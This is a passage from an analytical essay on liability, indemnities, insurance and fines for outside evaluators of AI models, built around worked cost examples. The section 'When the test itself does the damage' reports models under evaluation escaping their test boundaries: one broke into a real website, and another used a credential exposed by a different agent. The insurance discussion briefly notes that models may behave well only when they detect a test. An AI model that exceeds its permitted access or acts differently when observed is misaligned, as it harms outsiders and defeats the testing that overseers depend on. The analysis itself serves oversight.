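The table shows how much the thorough test, which costs $200,000, would save an evaluator with $50 million under each clause. For simplicity, the patients' injuries total $100 million, every claim succeeds, and the developer's indemnity also covers its own claims against the evaluator.

| Clause | Saving if the developer sues the evaluator | Saving if the patients sue the evaluator |
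|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cap at the fee | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Indemnity by the developer | $0 | $0 |
| Indemnity by the evaluator | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Ban on third-party reliance | $500,000 | $500,000 |

An evaluator with $5 million would skip the test whichever clause it signed, since the test never saves it more than $50,000.

The cap doesn't limit what the patients can recover from the evaluator, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The patients can still lose out indirectly. They will probably sue the developer first because it has more money. If the developer then tries to recover part of the damages from the evaluator, the cap limits the amount. The evaluator therefore has $50 million at stake if the patients sue it, and $500,000 if they don't.

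Courts refuse to enforce some caps on liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company had limited its liability to the owner of a Manhattan skyscraper, and its dispatcher allegedly ignored several signals from the building during a fire. New York's highest court held that the limit could not protect the company if it had been grossly negligent. An evaluator would probably lose its cap if it reported on a test it never ran, but not if it ran a standard test badly.

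The evaluator's indemnity can be harsher than ordinary liability. If it covers every loss connected with the evaluation, it works like strict liability, and the evaluator pays even when it did careful work. The ban on reliance protects the evaluator mainly against claimants such as lenders, who must show that they were meant to use the report. It does less against the patients' claim under section 324A, because that claim can rest on the developer's own reliance, which the contract permits.

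#### Money for the patients

An indemnity by the developer removes the evaluator's financial reason for care, but depending on its wording, it may also give the patients access to far more money. If the developer promises to repay what the evaluator has paid, it owes $5 million at most, because the evaluator can't pay more. If it promises to cover the evaluator's liability, it owes the full $100 million once the court gives judgment. The patients could then try to take over the evaluator's right to that money, even if they could not prove that the developer itself had been careless.

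The second wording also gives the developer a reason to want the thorough test, because the test would save it $1 million on average. The developer can specify the test in the contract, pay for it, and withhold the fee if the evaluator skips it. An evaluator that would save $200,000 by skipping the test but risks losing a $500,000 fee will run it if the developer has at least a 40% chance of noticing. This works even if the evaluator has only $5 million, when a threat of damages would not.

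### Why clients seldom sue their gatekeepers

Caps and indemnities against the client's own claims matter less if the client never sues. Shapira and Eckstein suspect that managers rarely sue their compliance advisers, even after a serious failure, partly because the managers chose the advisers and may have worked closely with them for years. Almost a third of the finance chiefs of America's 500 largest listed companies came from the big accounting firms that sell these services. Managers may also fear that an adviser would use the lawsuit to reveal who in the company had learned of the misconduct and when.

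Shapira and Eckstein's example of an adviser that escaped blame is the outside firm that audited sanitation at Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak. A Blue Bell vice president had told the board that the audits went well. The directors settled a shareholder lawsuit for $60 million, and the auditors paid nothing. Shapira and Eckstein do not claim that the auditors were careless, because there is too little public evidence to tell.

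An AI developer would have a further reason not to sue the evaluator. In the hospital case, it would defend itself against the patients by presenting the evaluator's report as proof of its own care, so it would struggle to argue in another court that the report was worthless. If the chance that the developer would sue after a disaster were 1 in 20, the thorough test would save the evaluator with $50 million only $25,000, even without a cap on liability.

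If the company does sue, the defendant may raise a defence called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), which bars a claimant from recovering losses that its own wrongdoing caused at least as much as the defendant's did. Courts treat what managers know as what the company knows, so a company whose managers broke the law may be unable to sue the adviser that missed it. The defence still applies after the company goes bankrupt. When the trustee for Bernard Madoff's collapsed investment business sued firms that he accused of taking part in the fraud, a court blocked the claims because the business had committed the fraud itself.

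Judges have justified the defence by saying that insiders are best placed to catch wrongdoing and that advisers already have reputations to protect. Shapira and Eckstein reply that companies hire advisers because directors can't find the wrongdoing themselves. The insurance group AIG, for example, paid its auditor $213 million. Shapira and Eckstein also argue that judges have misapplied the rule about managers' knowledge, which was developed to protect innocent outsiders who dealt with a company, not the people it hired to police its managers.

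For AI, much would depend on what the developer did wrong. If it illegally concealed test results from the evaluator and later sued the evaluator for missing the danger, the defence would fit well. If the developer was merely careless, a court would more likely reduce its damages.

Shareholders could sue the evaluator in the developer's name, but they would generally face the same defence. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, recognises exceptions, including one for advisers who help directors breach their duties. To use this exception, shareholders must offer evidence at the start of the case that both the directors and the adviser acted in bad faith. They would need internal documents for that, but Delaware judges held in 2001 and 2015 that investigating an outside adviser is not a proper reason to inspect a company's records.

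### The rules for financial auditors

American regulators do not let a listed company sign away its right to sue its auditor for negligence. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of staff answers, states that an auditor is not independent if the client agrees to protect it from liability for its own negligence. The staff take the same view of a clause that covers only losses from managers' deliberate lies. The SEC's older policy, quoted in Norris McLaughlin's *Accountable Independence*, explains that such an agreement removes or weakens "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration" of the problems in an audit.

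The SEC enforced this against Prager Metis, an accounting firm that also audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the SEC, the firm put indemnity clauses in 87 engagement letters with 62 clients, for 217 audits, reviews and examinations that earned it more than $3 million. King & Spalding's *Court denies motion to dismiss SEC claims for independence violations* explains that the clauses protected the firm from liability caused by its clients' misrepresentations. A federal court in Florida let the case proceed in May 2024, and the firm later settled for $1,205,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis settles SEC charges for faulty FTX audits*. An analysis on JD Supra objects that the older policy concerned only the auditor's own negligence, and that SEC staff "radically expanded" it in 2004 to cover every indemnity.

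Banking regulators object to caps on auditors' liability as well as indemnities. Five federal agencies warned that such limits may make audits less reliable, according to the OCC's *Federal Financial Regulatory Agencies Issue Interagency Advisory* (2006).

The rules for private American companies are looser. The accounting profession's *Code of Professional Conduct* (AICPA, 2014) lets a client indemnify its auditor against losses from managers' deliberate lies, but does not let the auditor indemnify the client for the client's own acts. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, an accountant may still breach the profession's conduct rules by accepting a clause that banking regulators forbid the client to sign.

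Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company can cap its auditor's liability if its shareholders approve. Each cap covers one financial year, and a court can award more if the cap is lower than what is fair and reasonable. Very few listed companies have agreed to one. The Act otherwise voids any promise by a company to excuse or indemnify its auditor for negligence, though the company may pay the auditor's legal costs after a successful defence.

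The European Commission recommended in 2008 that member states limit the liability of listed companies' auditors, except for intentional breaches. Each state could choose a fixed cap, liability in proportion to blame, or a limit set by contract. Germany sets the cap by law, at €16 million for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company, and the parties can't agree on a lower one.

### What AI contracts reveal

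Outsiders to the industry cannot tell whether AI evaluators have similar protection. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's agreements with outside testers, and none of the excerpts mentions liability or indemnity. They do show that the agreements' terms are confidential. A tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing its work, and the outputs of an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in cash or credits, and states that payment never depends on the results.

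Other developers have disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), one company said it preferred not to identify the organisations that had evaluated its model. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for AI audits, partly to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They point to a draft industry standard, AEF-1, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. A developer could disclose all of that without disclosing an indemnity.

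Secrecy matters because a reader who knows that the developer will pay for the evaluator's mistakes should trust the report a little less. The patients would probably see the contract eventually, since OpenAI's terms allow disclosure under a court order. That would help them decide whom to sue, but it would come years after the hospital chain had decided whether to trust the model.

### When the test itself does the damage

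In the summer of 2026, models being tested at two outside evaluators reached real systems on the internet. OpenAI (2026) described both cases, which were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

One evaluator, the security company Irregular, told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment. The invented name of a practice target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations, and affected third parties were told. By the time OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. It also reported related incidents in the same environment involving other developers' models.

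The other evaluator was the British government's AI Security Institute. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would, but had not told them how they could use it. It counted 19 events outside the intended boundary, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. The institute noticed unusual traffic three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI reported no harm to outsiders from its model's two actions.

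If the damage had been serious, the website's owner would have had a much easier case than the hospital patients, because Irregular ran the test and controlled its isolation. The main obstacle might be the type of loss, since American courts often reject negligence claims for lost income alone and disagree about whether damaged data counts as damaged property.

The owner could also sue the developer for supplying a model with lowered safeguards without checking the test environment. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees on isolation, internet access, monitoring and when to stop a test. American courts usually don't admit such improvements as proof of negligence in an earlier accident, but the victim of a later accident could use them to show that OpenAI knew which precautions were needed.

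A company could sue the British institute in Britain, where most ordinary negligence claims against the government have been allowed since 1947. A foreign company that sued at home would face the argument that one state's courts can't judge another state. It would also have to work out which developer's model did the damage. In one of the two events, OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed.

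The contract would then decide who finally paid. Suppose an escape during a test would do $2 million of damage to a stranger, and a $20,000 check of the test's isolation would cut the chance of an escape from 3% to 1%. The check prevents $40,000 of expected harm. An evaluator with $5 million can pay for the whole loss, so it will run the check if it bears that loss. If the developer pays the victim and the contract caps the evaluator's share at its $500,000 fee, the check saves the evaluator only $10,000, so the evaluator will skip it. If the developer has promised a full indemnity, the check saves the evaluator nothing.

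### Which rule fits AI evaluation?

The SEC's ban on indemnities suits these containment failures because the evaluator controls the test environment, precautions cost little, and the evaluator can often pay for the damage. If losses exceed the evaluator's assets, the developer could pay the excess, which would give it a reason to inspect the environment before handing over a model.

The ban is harder to defend when a small evaluator clears a system by mistake. The threat of damages is too weak to make a firm with $5 million run the thorough test, but the firm still faces a 2% risk of bankruptcy on every job. If it took ten of these jobs a year and patients always won their suits, its chance of bankruptcy would be about 18% a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors facing liability out of proportion to their fees may rationally decline the riskiest systems, where independent testing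 is most valuable. An indemnity would keep the evaluator in business and, with the right wording, give patients a defendant that can pay.

The same indemnity would remove an effective incentive for careful testing at a consulting company with $50 million or more. Lawmakers could therefore let developers indemnify only evaluators below a certain size, though large firms might respond by moving their testing into small subsidiaries.

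An evaluator should not be indemnified for a report it knows to be false, because indemnity would remove a threat of damages that deters even a firm with $5 million. The AICPA's exception for managers' lies also makes more sense for AI evaluators than for financial auditors. An auditor can demand records and refuse to sign without them, whereas most evaluators see only what the developer chooses to show them.

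An indemnity would make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. After the hospital attack, the evaluator might be best placed to testify that the developer had withheld a document, but it would also need the developer's money to survive the lawsuit. The contract would have to bar the developer from withdrawing the indemnity over anything the evaluator publishes or says in court.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

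Some researchers want legislatures to protect evaluators directly. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop whose participants called for legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. Researchers who test a public model without a contract may breach terms of service written to stop misuse, and they fear losing their accounts or being sued. According to Brundage and colleagues, contracted auditors worry instead that a developer might sue over an honest report that caused a backlash against its products or lowered its share price.

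Developers can remove much of this threat by publishing permission to test, opening a channel for reporting problems, and promising not to retaliate against people who find them. But a developer can give up only its own rights. It can't permit a tester to enter someone else's website, and it can't waive the patients' claims, so protecting testers from third parties' claims would require legislation.

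That is also where a safe harbour could do the most damage. In the hospital case, the developer would cite the evaluator's report to show that it had been careful, and the evaluator would cite the safe harbour. The patients would recover nothing from either, which is the "liability gap" that Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to avoid. They are also wary of shielding developers that submit to audits from liability, and think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A legislature could close the gap by protecting the evaluator only where the developer remains liable for the same harm and cannot use the report as a defence.

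Under the proposal, evaluators would have to work in good faith under disclosed rules of engagement, report vulnerabilities responsibly, and not steal or misuse sensitive information. They would be protected from account suspensions and lawsuits, but not for conduct that independently broke the law. An evaluator whose model broke into a stranger's website might therefore lose the protection, even if the break-in was an accident.

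The protection would also depend on following established best practice, and few such practices exist for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body modelled on the American audit regulator could write them. Irregular is preparing a paper on how to contain cyber evaluations, which could become a starting point. But a standard that an evaluator writes after its own accident should not determine whether that evaluator is immune from later claims.

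Evaluators would still have to prove in court that they had met the conditions. If that cost $2 million, an evaluator with $5 million could win its case and still lose 40% of its assets. In California and many other states, judges can already dismiss weak lawsuits over statements on public issues early and make the claimant pay the defendant's legal costs. An evaluator sued over a critical published report could probably use those laws now, and a safe harbour could extend the same procedure to lawsuits over the testing itself.

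## Can insurance or capital requirements give a small evaluator enough to lose?

An indemnity or a safe harbour reduces what an evaluator can lose. Lawmakers could instead increase it by requiring organisations to have a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance before they evaluate AI models. Nearly every American state already requires car owners to have insurance, and some require insurance or proof of assets from companies that transport hazardous waste. Shavell compared the two requirements in 2005 and found that the choice between them depends heavily on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are.

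### Shutting people out or making them insure

Shavell assumes that the government can check how much money people have but not how much care they take, so it can't enforce an order to be careful. In the model, people decide whether to take up a risky activity, and courts hold them strictly liable for any harm they cause.

A minimum asset rule bars the people with the least money, who have the weakest reasons to be careful or to avoid activities that do more harm than good. But it also bars some people whose work would be worth its risks. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always lower than the harm, because someone whose assets are slightly less than the harm already has nearly the right incentives. In his basic model, the rule changes who takes part but does not make anyone more careful.

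Compulsory insurance lets poorer people take part in a risky activity, provided that their cover and remaining assets together reach the required amount. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to lose only $1,000 in court. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, they must pay a fair premium of $5,000 before they start, so they are more likely to give up an activity that isn't worth its risks.

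In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, regardless of precautions. A third of people would gain 15 from it and the rest would gain 5. Only those who would gain 15 should take part, since the expected harm is 10. A minimum asset requirement must be set at 50 to keep out the people who would gain 5, but it also keeps out anyone with less than 50 who would gain 15. Requiring full insurance, which costs 10, deters the people who would gain 5 and lets those who would gain 15 take part if they have at least 10.

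Insurance still shuts out people who can't afford the premium. Shavell thinks this is less of a problem for firms, because they can borrow against expected profits, but a charity such as METR has no profits.

If the insurer can observe care, it will charge careful customers less, and Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is then better than the best asset requirement. If the insurer can't observe care, insurance makes people less careful. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 liability and has $80,000 of cover can lose only $20,000 instead of $100,000. If the liability were $1 million, they would still go bankrupt with a $500,000 policy, and after paying a $30,000 premium they would have only $170,000 to lose.

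Even the small loss of assets from paying an insurance premium can change behaviour. In another of Shavell's examples, people with assets of 50 take a precaution that costs 2.49 because it reduces their expected liability by 2.50. Once they have paid a premium, they have less than 50 to lose, and the precaution is no longer worth its cost. A minimum asset requirement alone works better in that case.

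### A premium that follows the testing

Under strict liability, the hypothetical evaluator's thorough test pays for itself only if the firm has at least $20 million. If lawmakers made that the minimum, the evaluator would have to raise another $15 million or shut down. METR would have fallen far short of the minimum at the end of 2024, but it would probably qualify after its fundraising in 2026.

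An evaluator that raised the money to meet an asset requirement would have more to lose, so for firms the requirement can make them more careful as well as exclude the poorest. But claimants have to remain able to reach the money. Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that most Americans are judgment-proof because the law protects their homes, trusts and retirement savings from claimants, not because they are poor. A licensing agency would have to ignore assets that a court couldn't seize, and check that the owners didn't withdraw the capital after getting the licence.

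Insurance could produce the same incentive without the $15 million. Suppose the law requires $25 million of cover and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium is $500,000 if the evaluator runs the ordinary test, which leaves a 2% risk, and $250,000 if it runs the thorough one, which leaves a 1% risk. The thorough test costs $200,000 more but saves $250,000 in premiums, so the evaluator runs it. With $20 million of cover, the evaluator would break even.

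The table shows how much the thorough test saves the evaluator if every claim succeeds and the loss is $100 million. Claimants often settle for what the insurance pays, because pursuing a small firm for the rest takes time and money, so the table lists that case separately.

| Cover | Premium | Saving if claimants settle for the insurance | Saving if they also take the evaluator's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
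| None | None | Not applicable | $50,000 |
| $25 million | $500,000, or $250,000 with the thorough test | $250,000 | about $290,000 |
| $25 million | $500,000 for either test | $0 | about $45,000 |
| $100 million | $2 million, or $1 million with the thorough test | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million for either test | $0 | $0 |

A flat premium can therefore be worse than no insurance. The patients would recover far more money, but the evaluator would lose even the small incentive it had to take care.

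Developers or donors would also have to pay the premium. If the evaluator's ordinary costs are $400,000, it must charge $850,000 for a thorough test with $25 million of cover, up from $500,000 for its present service. A leading developer could easily afford that. METR charges no fee, so its donors would pay. Ten tests a year would add $2.5 million in premiums to its spending, which was $8.2 million in 2024.

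#### What an insurer can see

An insurer could ask for test records and computing bills, and pay another expert to repeat a sample of the tests. Whether it does so depends on the size of the policy. Reducing the chance of a claim by one percentage point is worth $250,000 to an insurer that has promised $25 million, but only $20,000 to one that has promised $2 million. Insurers commonly price professional cover by a firm's income, type of work and past claims, which is cheaper than checking each job but comes close to a flat premium. An insurer can learn little from any inspection if the model behaved well only because it detected the test.

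Insurers also base premiums on expected legal claims, which can fall even if harm does not. If a free disclaimer halved the evaluator's chance of being held liable, it would cut the premium for the ordinary test from $500,000 to $250,000, as much as the thorough test would. The thorough test would then save only another $125,000, so the evaluator would skip it. A law requiring insurance would therefore also have to stop evaluators from disclaiming liability to injured strangers, or insurers might reward disclaimers instead of thorough testing.

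Shavell also considers the opposite policy, a ban on liability insurance. Risk-averse people might buy some insurance even though their assets are smaller than the harm, and they might take more care without it. A ban could make an evaluator fear bankruptcy more, but the patients would get at most $5 million, and some evaluators would stop doing evaluations.

### The cover professionals already carry

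Accountants have long had to insure themselves. The professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales requires firms to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims arising from errors in their work. The minimum cover is two and a half times yearly fees for small firms and about £2 million for larger ones. California requires accounting firms organised as limited liability partnerships to have between $1 million and $5 million of security, which can be insurance, money held in trust or a mixture.

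These amounts suit a local accountant's mistakes but are too small to influence how an evaluator tests frontier models. An evaluator with $5 million in yearly fees would need only about $2.7 million of cover under the English rule. Even if the premium perfectly reflected the quality of its testing, the thorough test would lower the premium by only $27,000.

The timing of the cover matters as well as the amount. Professional indemnity insurance usually pays only for claims made while the policy is running. If the evaluator closed a year after its report and the patients sued a year later, the policy it held when it made the mistake would not pay them. Lawmakers would have to make evaluators buy cover that continues for some years after they stop work.

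#### Notified bodies and Article 31(9)

The EU's medical device rules require notified bodies to carry liability insurance whose value matches the scale of their work and the riskiness of the devices they certify. Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires only "appropriate" liability insurance for conformity assessments, unless the member state takes on the liability or carries out the assessment itself.

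Langenbucher thinks the insurance required by Article 31(9) probably protects the manufacturer and not injured strangers. If so, an insurer would base the premium on what the manufacturer might claim, and a notified body would save little by reducing the danger to anyone else. Even a policy that covered strangers would pay only what the notified body legally owed them, so a woman with a faulty implant could be compensated under French law but not under German law. Article 31(9) also doesn't apply to evaluators of frontier models, such as METR.

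#### PIP's policy

PIP, the breast implant maker, also had liability insurance, which French law required makers of medical products to carry. According to French press reports at the time, its policy from Allianz paid no more than about €3 million. That would be about €220 for each of the 13,456 women whose claims against TÜV Rheinland the court in Aix accepted.

The policy covered only harm suffered in France and its overseas territories, although PIP sold most of its implants abroad. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2020 that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to this limit. Allianz also asked the French courts to cancel the policy because PIP had lied to it about the gel.

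Lawmakers could prevent each of these problems by setting a realistic minimum, requiring cover wherever the product is used, and making the insurer pay victims even if its customer lied. Compulsory motor insurance in Europe generally works that way, and the insurer can then seek repayment from the driver. These rules would also give insurers more reason to investigate. PIP's insurer, with €3 million at stake, had little reason to check which gel the company was buying.

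### What insurers offered in 2026

An evaluator that needed $25 million of cover in 2026 would have been looking for it while insurers were introducing exclusions for generative AI. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

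Filing an exclusion with regulators only gives an insurer the option of using it. AIG, for example, adopts the standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if they imposed AI exclusions.

General liability policies usually leave out professional work, so an evaluator would depend mainly on professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover. Some exclusions in this market would remove almost everything an evaluator needs. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes three of them:

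- Berkley's excludes claims arising from the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". The hospital patients' claim arises from a criminal's use of a model, so the insurer could refuse to pay however carefully the evaluator had worked.
- Hamilton Select's excludes claims involving any use of generative AI by the insured. An evaluator uses the model whenever it runs a test.
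- Philadelphia Insurance's excludes content that the insured creates for someone else with generative AI. This could apply to a report that an evaluator prepared with the help of a model, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

Other insurers have begun to offer explicit cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to either covering it expressly or excluding it completely. CFC is among the insurers adding AI wording to professional liability policies, so an evaluator could plausibly start there.

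Much of the other new cover is for companies that build or use AI. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Cowbell plans to begin offering small American businesses a policy in January 2027 for AI agents that exceed their authority or produce unsafe results (National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*). Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a model listed in advance, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Both restrictions would make cover hard to use for an evaluator whose job is to examine unreleased models that nobody fully understands.

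Insurers keep most of their prices private, but Munich Re's coverage limit is above the $20 million at which the thorough test becomes worthwhile. If an insurer sold evaluators similar coverage, a small firm could have enough to lose, but the premium would have to depend on the quality of its testing.

Strict liability could also leave a gap in insurance cover. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that errors and omissions cover generally requires an allegation that the insured did something wrong. Under strict liability the patients wouldn't need to allege wrongdoing, so a law imposing it would have to specify that the compulsory policy pays anyway.

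#### The developers' problem

Developers need far more cover than insurers sell. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He may benefit from talk of a shortage, but Anthropic, which has no such interest, warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Even an ordinary legal dispute can exceed a policy. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

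Insurers have to plan for many claims arriving at once as well as for large individual claims. A fire insurer can cover one burned house because the other houses it insures usually don't burn at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products with 55 AI threats and argues that the new problem is dependence on a few foundation models, the large models on which many products run. One flaw could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

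Evaluators' losses could also be correlated. If several evaluators used the same method and new models learned to recognise it, all their clearances would become unreliable at once. An insurer that had covered ten such evaluators for $25 million each might then owe $250 million in a single year, after collecting only $2.5 million in premiums if each had run one thorough test.

### Insurers in place of verifiers

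In his July 2026 essay against letting developers choose their own verifiers, Weil proposed giving insurers the job that several bills would give to licensed verifiers. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would decide which safety practices to require and what to charge. Insurers could hire independent evaluators, which would then answer to a client that loses money when evaluators are too lenient.

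Weil wrote that California's SB 813 had failed, but a version without the liability shield became law in September. His concern about who pays the verifiers still applies to the new law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil also suggested amending it so that insurers do the verifying.

This arrangement would suit the hypothetical evaluator better than a threat of damages. The evaluator wouldn't need $20 million, because the insurer would have the money at stake and could specify the thorough test, pay for it and check the results. If the evaluator skipped the test, it would risk losing its best customers.

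Supporters of licensed verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American organisation whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history supports his proposal. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they paid when buildings burned down and needed honest assessments of electricity. He argues that UL earned its authority during the decades when it answered to insurers.

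Manufacturers now pay for UL's testing. Weil explains that this still works because the buyer of an electrical product is usually the person it might hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that customers trust. That incentive doesn't help the hospital patients, who weren't the developer's customers. Weil's modern model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate how well cars avoid accidents.

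#### How much the insurer stands to lose

Unlike fire insurers, AI insurers would not have most of their customers' losses at stake. An insurer that wrote a $50 million policy should pay up to $500,000 to reduce the chance of a ruinous claim by one percentage point, while a $1 trillion developer that the claim would bankrupt should pay up to $10 billion for the same reduction. Requiring the largest developers to carry insurance of that size would give them a second opinion from someone with money at risk, but almost no additional reason to take care.

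Insurance would do much more for small developers. A start-up with $50 million that causes a $100 million loss can pay only half. If it also had a $50 million policy, its victims could recover everything, and both the start-up and the insurer would have reason to prevent the accident.

Weil accepts that insurers are also judgment-proof for the most extreme losses. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion in capital covers a developer that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. Cutting the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society but only $10 million to the insurer. He therefore limits the proposal to harms that private capital can pay for, which he calls the insurable layer. For larger harms, he would share the cost among developers and the government, keep public oversight, and require insurers to publish their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones.

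That last measure has the same weakness as the insurance. If an insurer's mistaken assessment came to light only through the catastrophe, the insurer would already be bankrupt by the time a court ordered it to pay for the false assessment.

### Prices, newcomers and captured insurers

The most common objection is that nobody has the data to price these risks. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and that they insured satellites and nuclear reactors before any had failed. They could look at a model's computing power, test results and uses, charge more when there is little evidence, and reassess the risk when a developer starts a large new training run.

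His examples show that insurers will cover unfamiliar risks up to a limit, but not that they will price them accurately. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance each year of costing the insurer $1 billion, so a fair premium is $10 million. A rival that charges $5 million has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. If it does, its managers will appear more skilful than the careful insurer's, and it will probably have won most of the careful insurer's customers. Fire insurers could learn from thousands of fires every year, whereas only a handful of developers train frontier models, and most years may pass without a large claim.

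Insurers can also exclude a risk they don't understand. Stewarts notes that cyber policies now widely exclude attacks by states, following bulletins from the Lloyd's insurance market in 2022 and 2024. A legal minimum would have to specify which harms the policy must cover as well as how much it must pay.

Charging more for uncertainty is useful only if better testing reduces the charge. Suppose an insurer triples the evaluator's premiums for $25 million of cover, to $1.5 million with the ordinary test and $750,000 with the thorough one. Running the thorough test then saves the evaluator $750,000 in premiums. If the insurer instead adds $500,000 to both of the original premiums, the premium with the thorough test is still $750,000, but the saving is only $250,000. The evaluator has to charge a fee of $1.35 million either way.

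Such fees would favour established firms. An insurer can judge a large consulting company by its record, but a new evaluator has none and might pay the highest premium or find no insurer. Testing methods are changing quickly, and a rule that admitted only big firms could exclude some of the people most likely to improve those methods. American states have a similar problem with drivers whom no company wants to insure, and they divide those drivers among insurers. A state could do the same for evaluators that met a basic standard, or pay part of their premiums, as long as the subsidy didn't shrink when they tested better.

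Developers could also capture their insurers. An insurer with five frontier customers would lose a fifth of that business if its strictness drove one away. Weil answers that it would lose more by underpricing the risk, but that depends on how much of the risk it keeps. Insurers routinely pass risk to reinsurers. One that sold a $50 million policy and reinsured 90% of it would have $5 million at stake, the same as the hypothetical evaluator. A developer could also set up its own insurance subsidiary, as many large companies do, which would mean insuring itself with its own money. Lawmakers would have to require outside insurers to keep a substantial share of each policy, and developers to bear part of each loss, as Weil recommends.

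Insurance can discourage executives from looking for safety problems. David Sacks, who sits on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord on internal controls. If staff reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors and officers personally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problems they heard about, but also a reason to avoid hearing about them. A policy could weaken the incentive to avoid reports by withdrawing cover only from executives who ignored a report or failed to commission tests.

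## Can false claims about safety testing be punished before anyone is harmed?

A regulator could fine an evaluator immediately for claiming to have run a test it never ran, because the lie is complete once it is told. The regulator would not need to show that a patient was injured or that the missing test would have prevented any harm. Courts and insurers, by contrast, base what a careless evaluator pays on the harm that follows, and most wrong clearances lead to no harm.

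### What it takes to deter a lie

The economics goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who gains G by breaking a rule, and whom the authorities catch with probability p, will lose by it on average if the fine F is large enough:

F > G / p

Suppose a developer pays the hypothetical evaluator for the thorough test, but the evaluator runs the ordinary one and claims to have run the thorough one. It saves $200,000. If the authorities catch one such lie in ten, a fine just above $2 million is enough to make lying unprofitable, and the evaluator can pay that out of its $5 million.

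The threat of damages does not deter the same firm, because running the thorough test saves it only $50,000 in expected damages. Fines work better partly because the size of the job limits the gain from a lie, so the fine needed to deter this lie is $2 million whether the model could do $100 million of damage or $2 trillion. The evaluator also expects to pay a fine in 10% of cases, whereas a wrong clearance leads to harm in only 2%.

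The judgment-proof problem returns if lies are hard to catch, or if they gain the evaluator more than the cost of a test. An evaluator that lies to keep a client might gain $1 million in future profit on top of the $200,000 it saves by skipping the test. The table shows the fine at which each lie stops being profitable.

| Chance of detection | Gain of $200,000 | Gain of $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
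| 50% | $400,000 | $2.4 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $12 million |
| 4% | $5 million | $30 million |
| 2% | $10 million | $60 million |

With $5 million, the evaluator could pay the fines in the first three rows for the smaller gain, but only the fine in the first row for the larger gain.

Economists often prefer to base fines on harm rather than on the violator's gain. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave a good reason in 1994. If a regulator bases the fine on the gain and slightly underestimates it, breaking the rule is profitable. But in the hospital case, skipping the thorough test adds $1 million of expected harm, so with a one in ten chance of detection, a fine based on harm would be $10 million, twice what the evaluator owns. If the regulator instead based the fine on the gain, and thought the evaluator had saved $150,000 when it had saved $200,000, it would set the fine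 at $1.5 million and the evaluator would come out $50,000 ahead on average. The regulator can guard against this error by setting the fine well above the amount its estimate implies. A fine of $4 million would deter any gain below $400,000, and because no false report is worth having, there is little risk of deterring too much.

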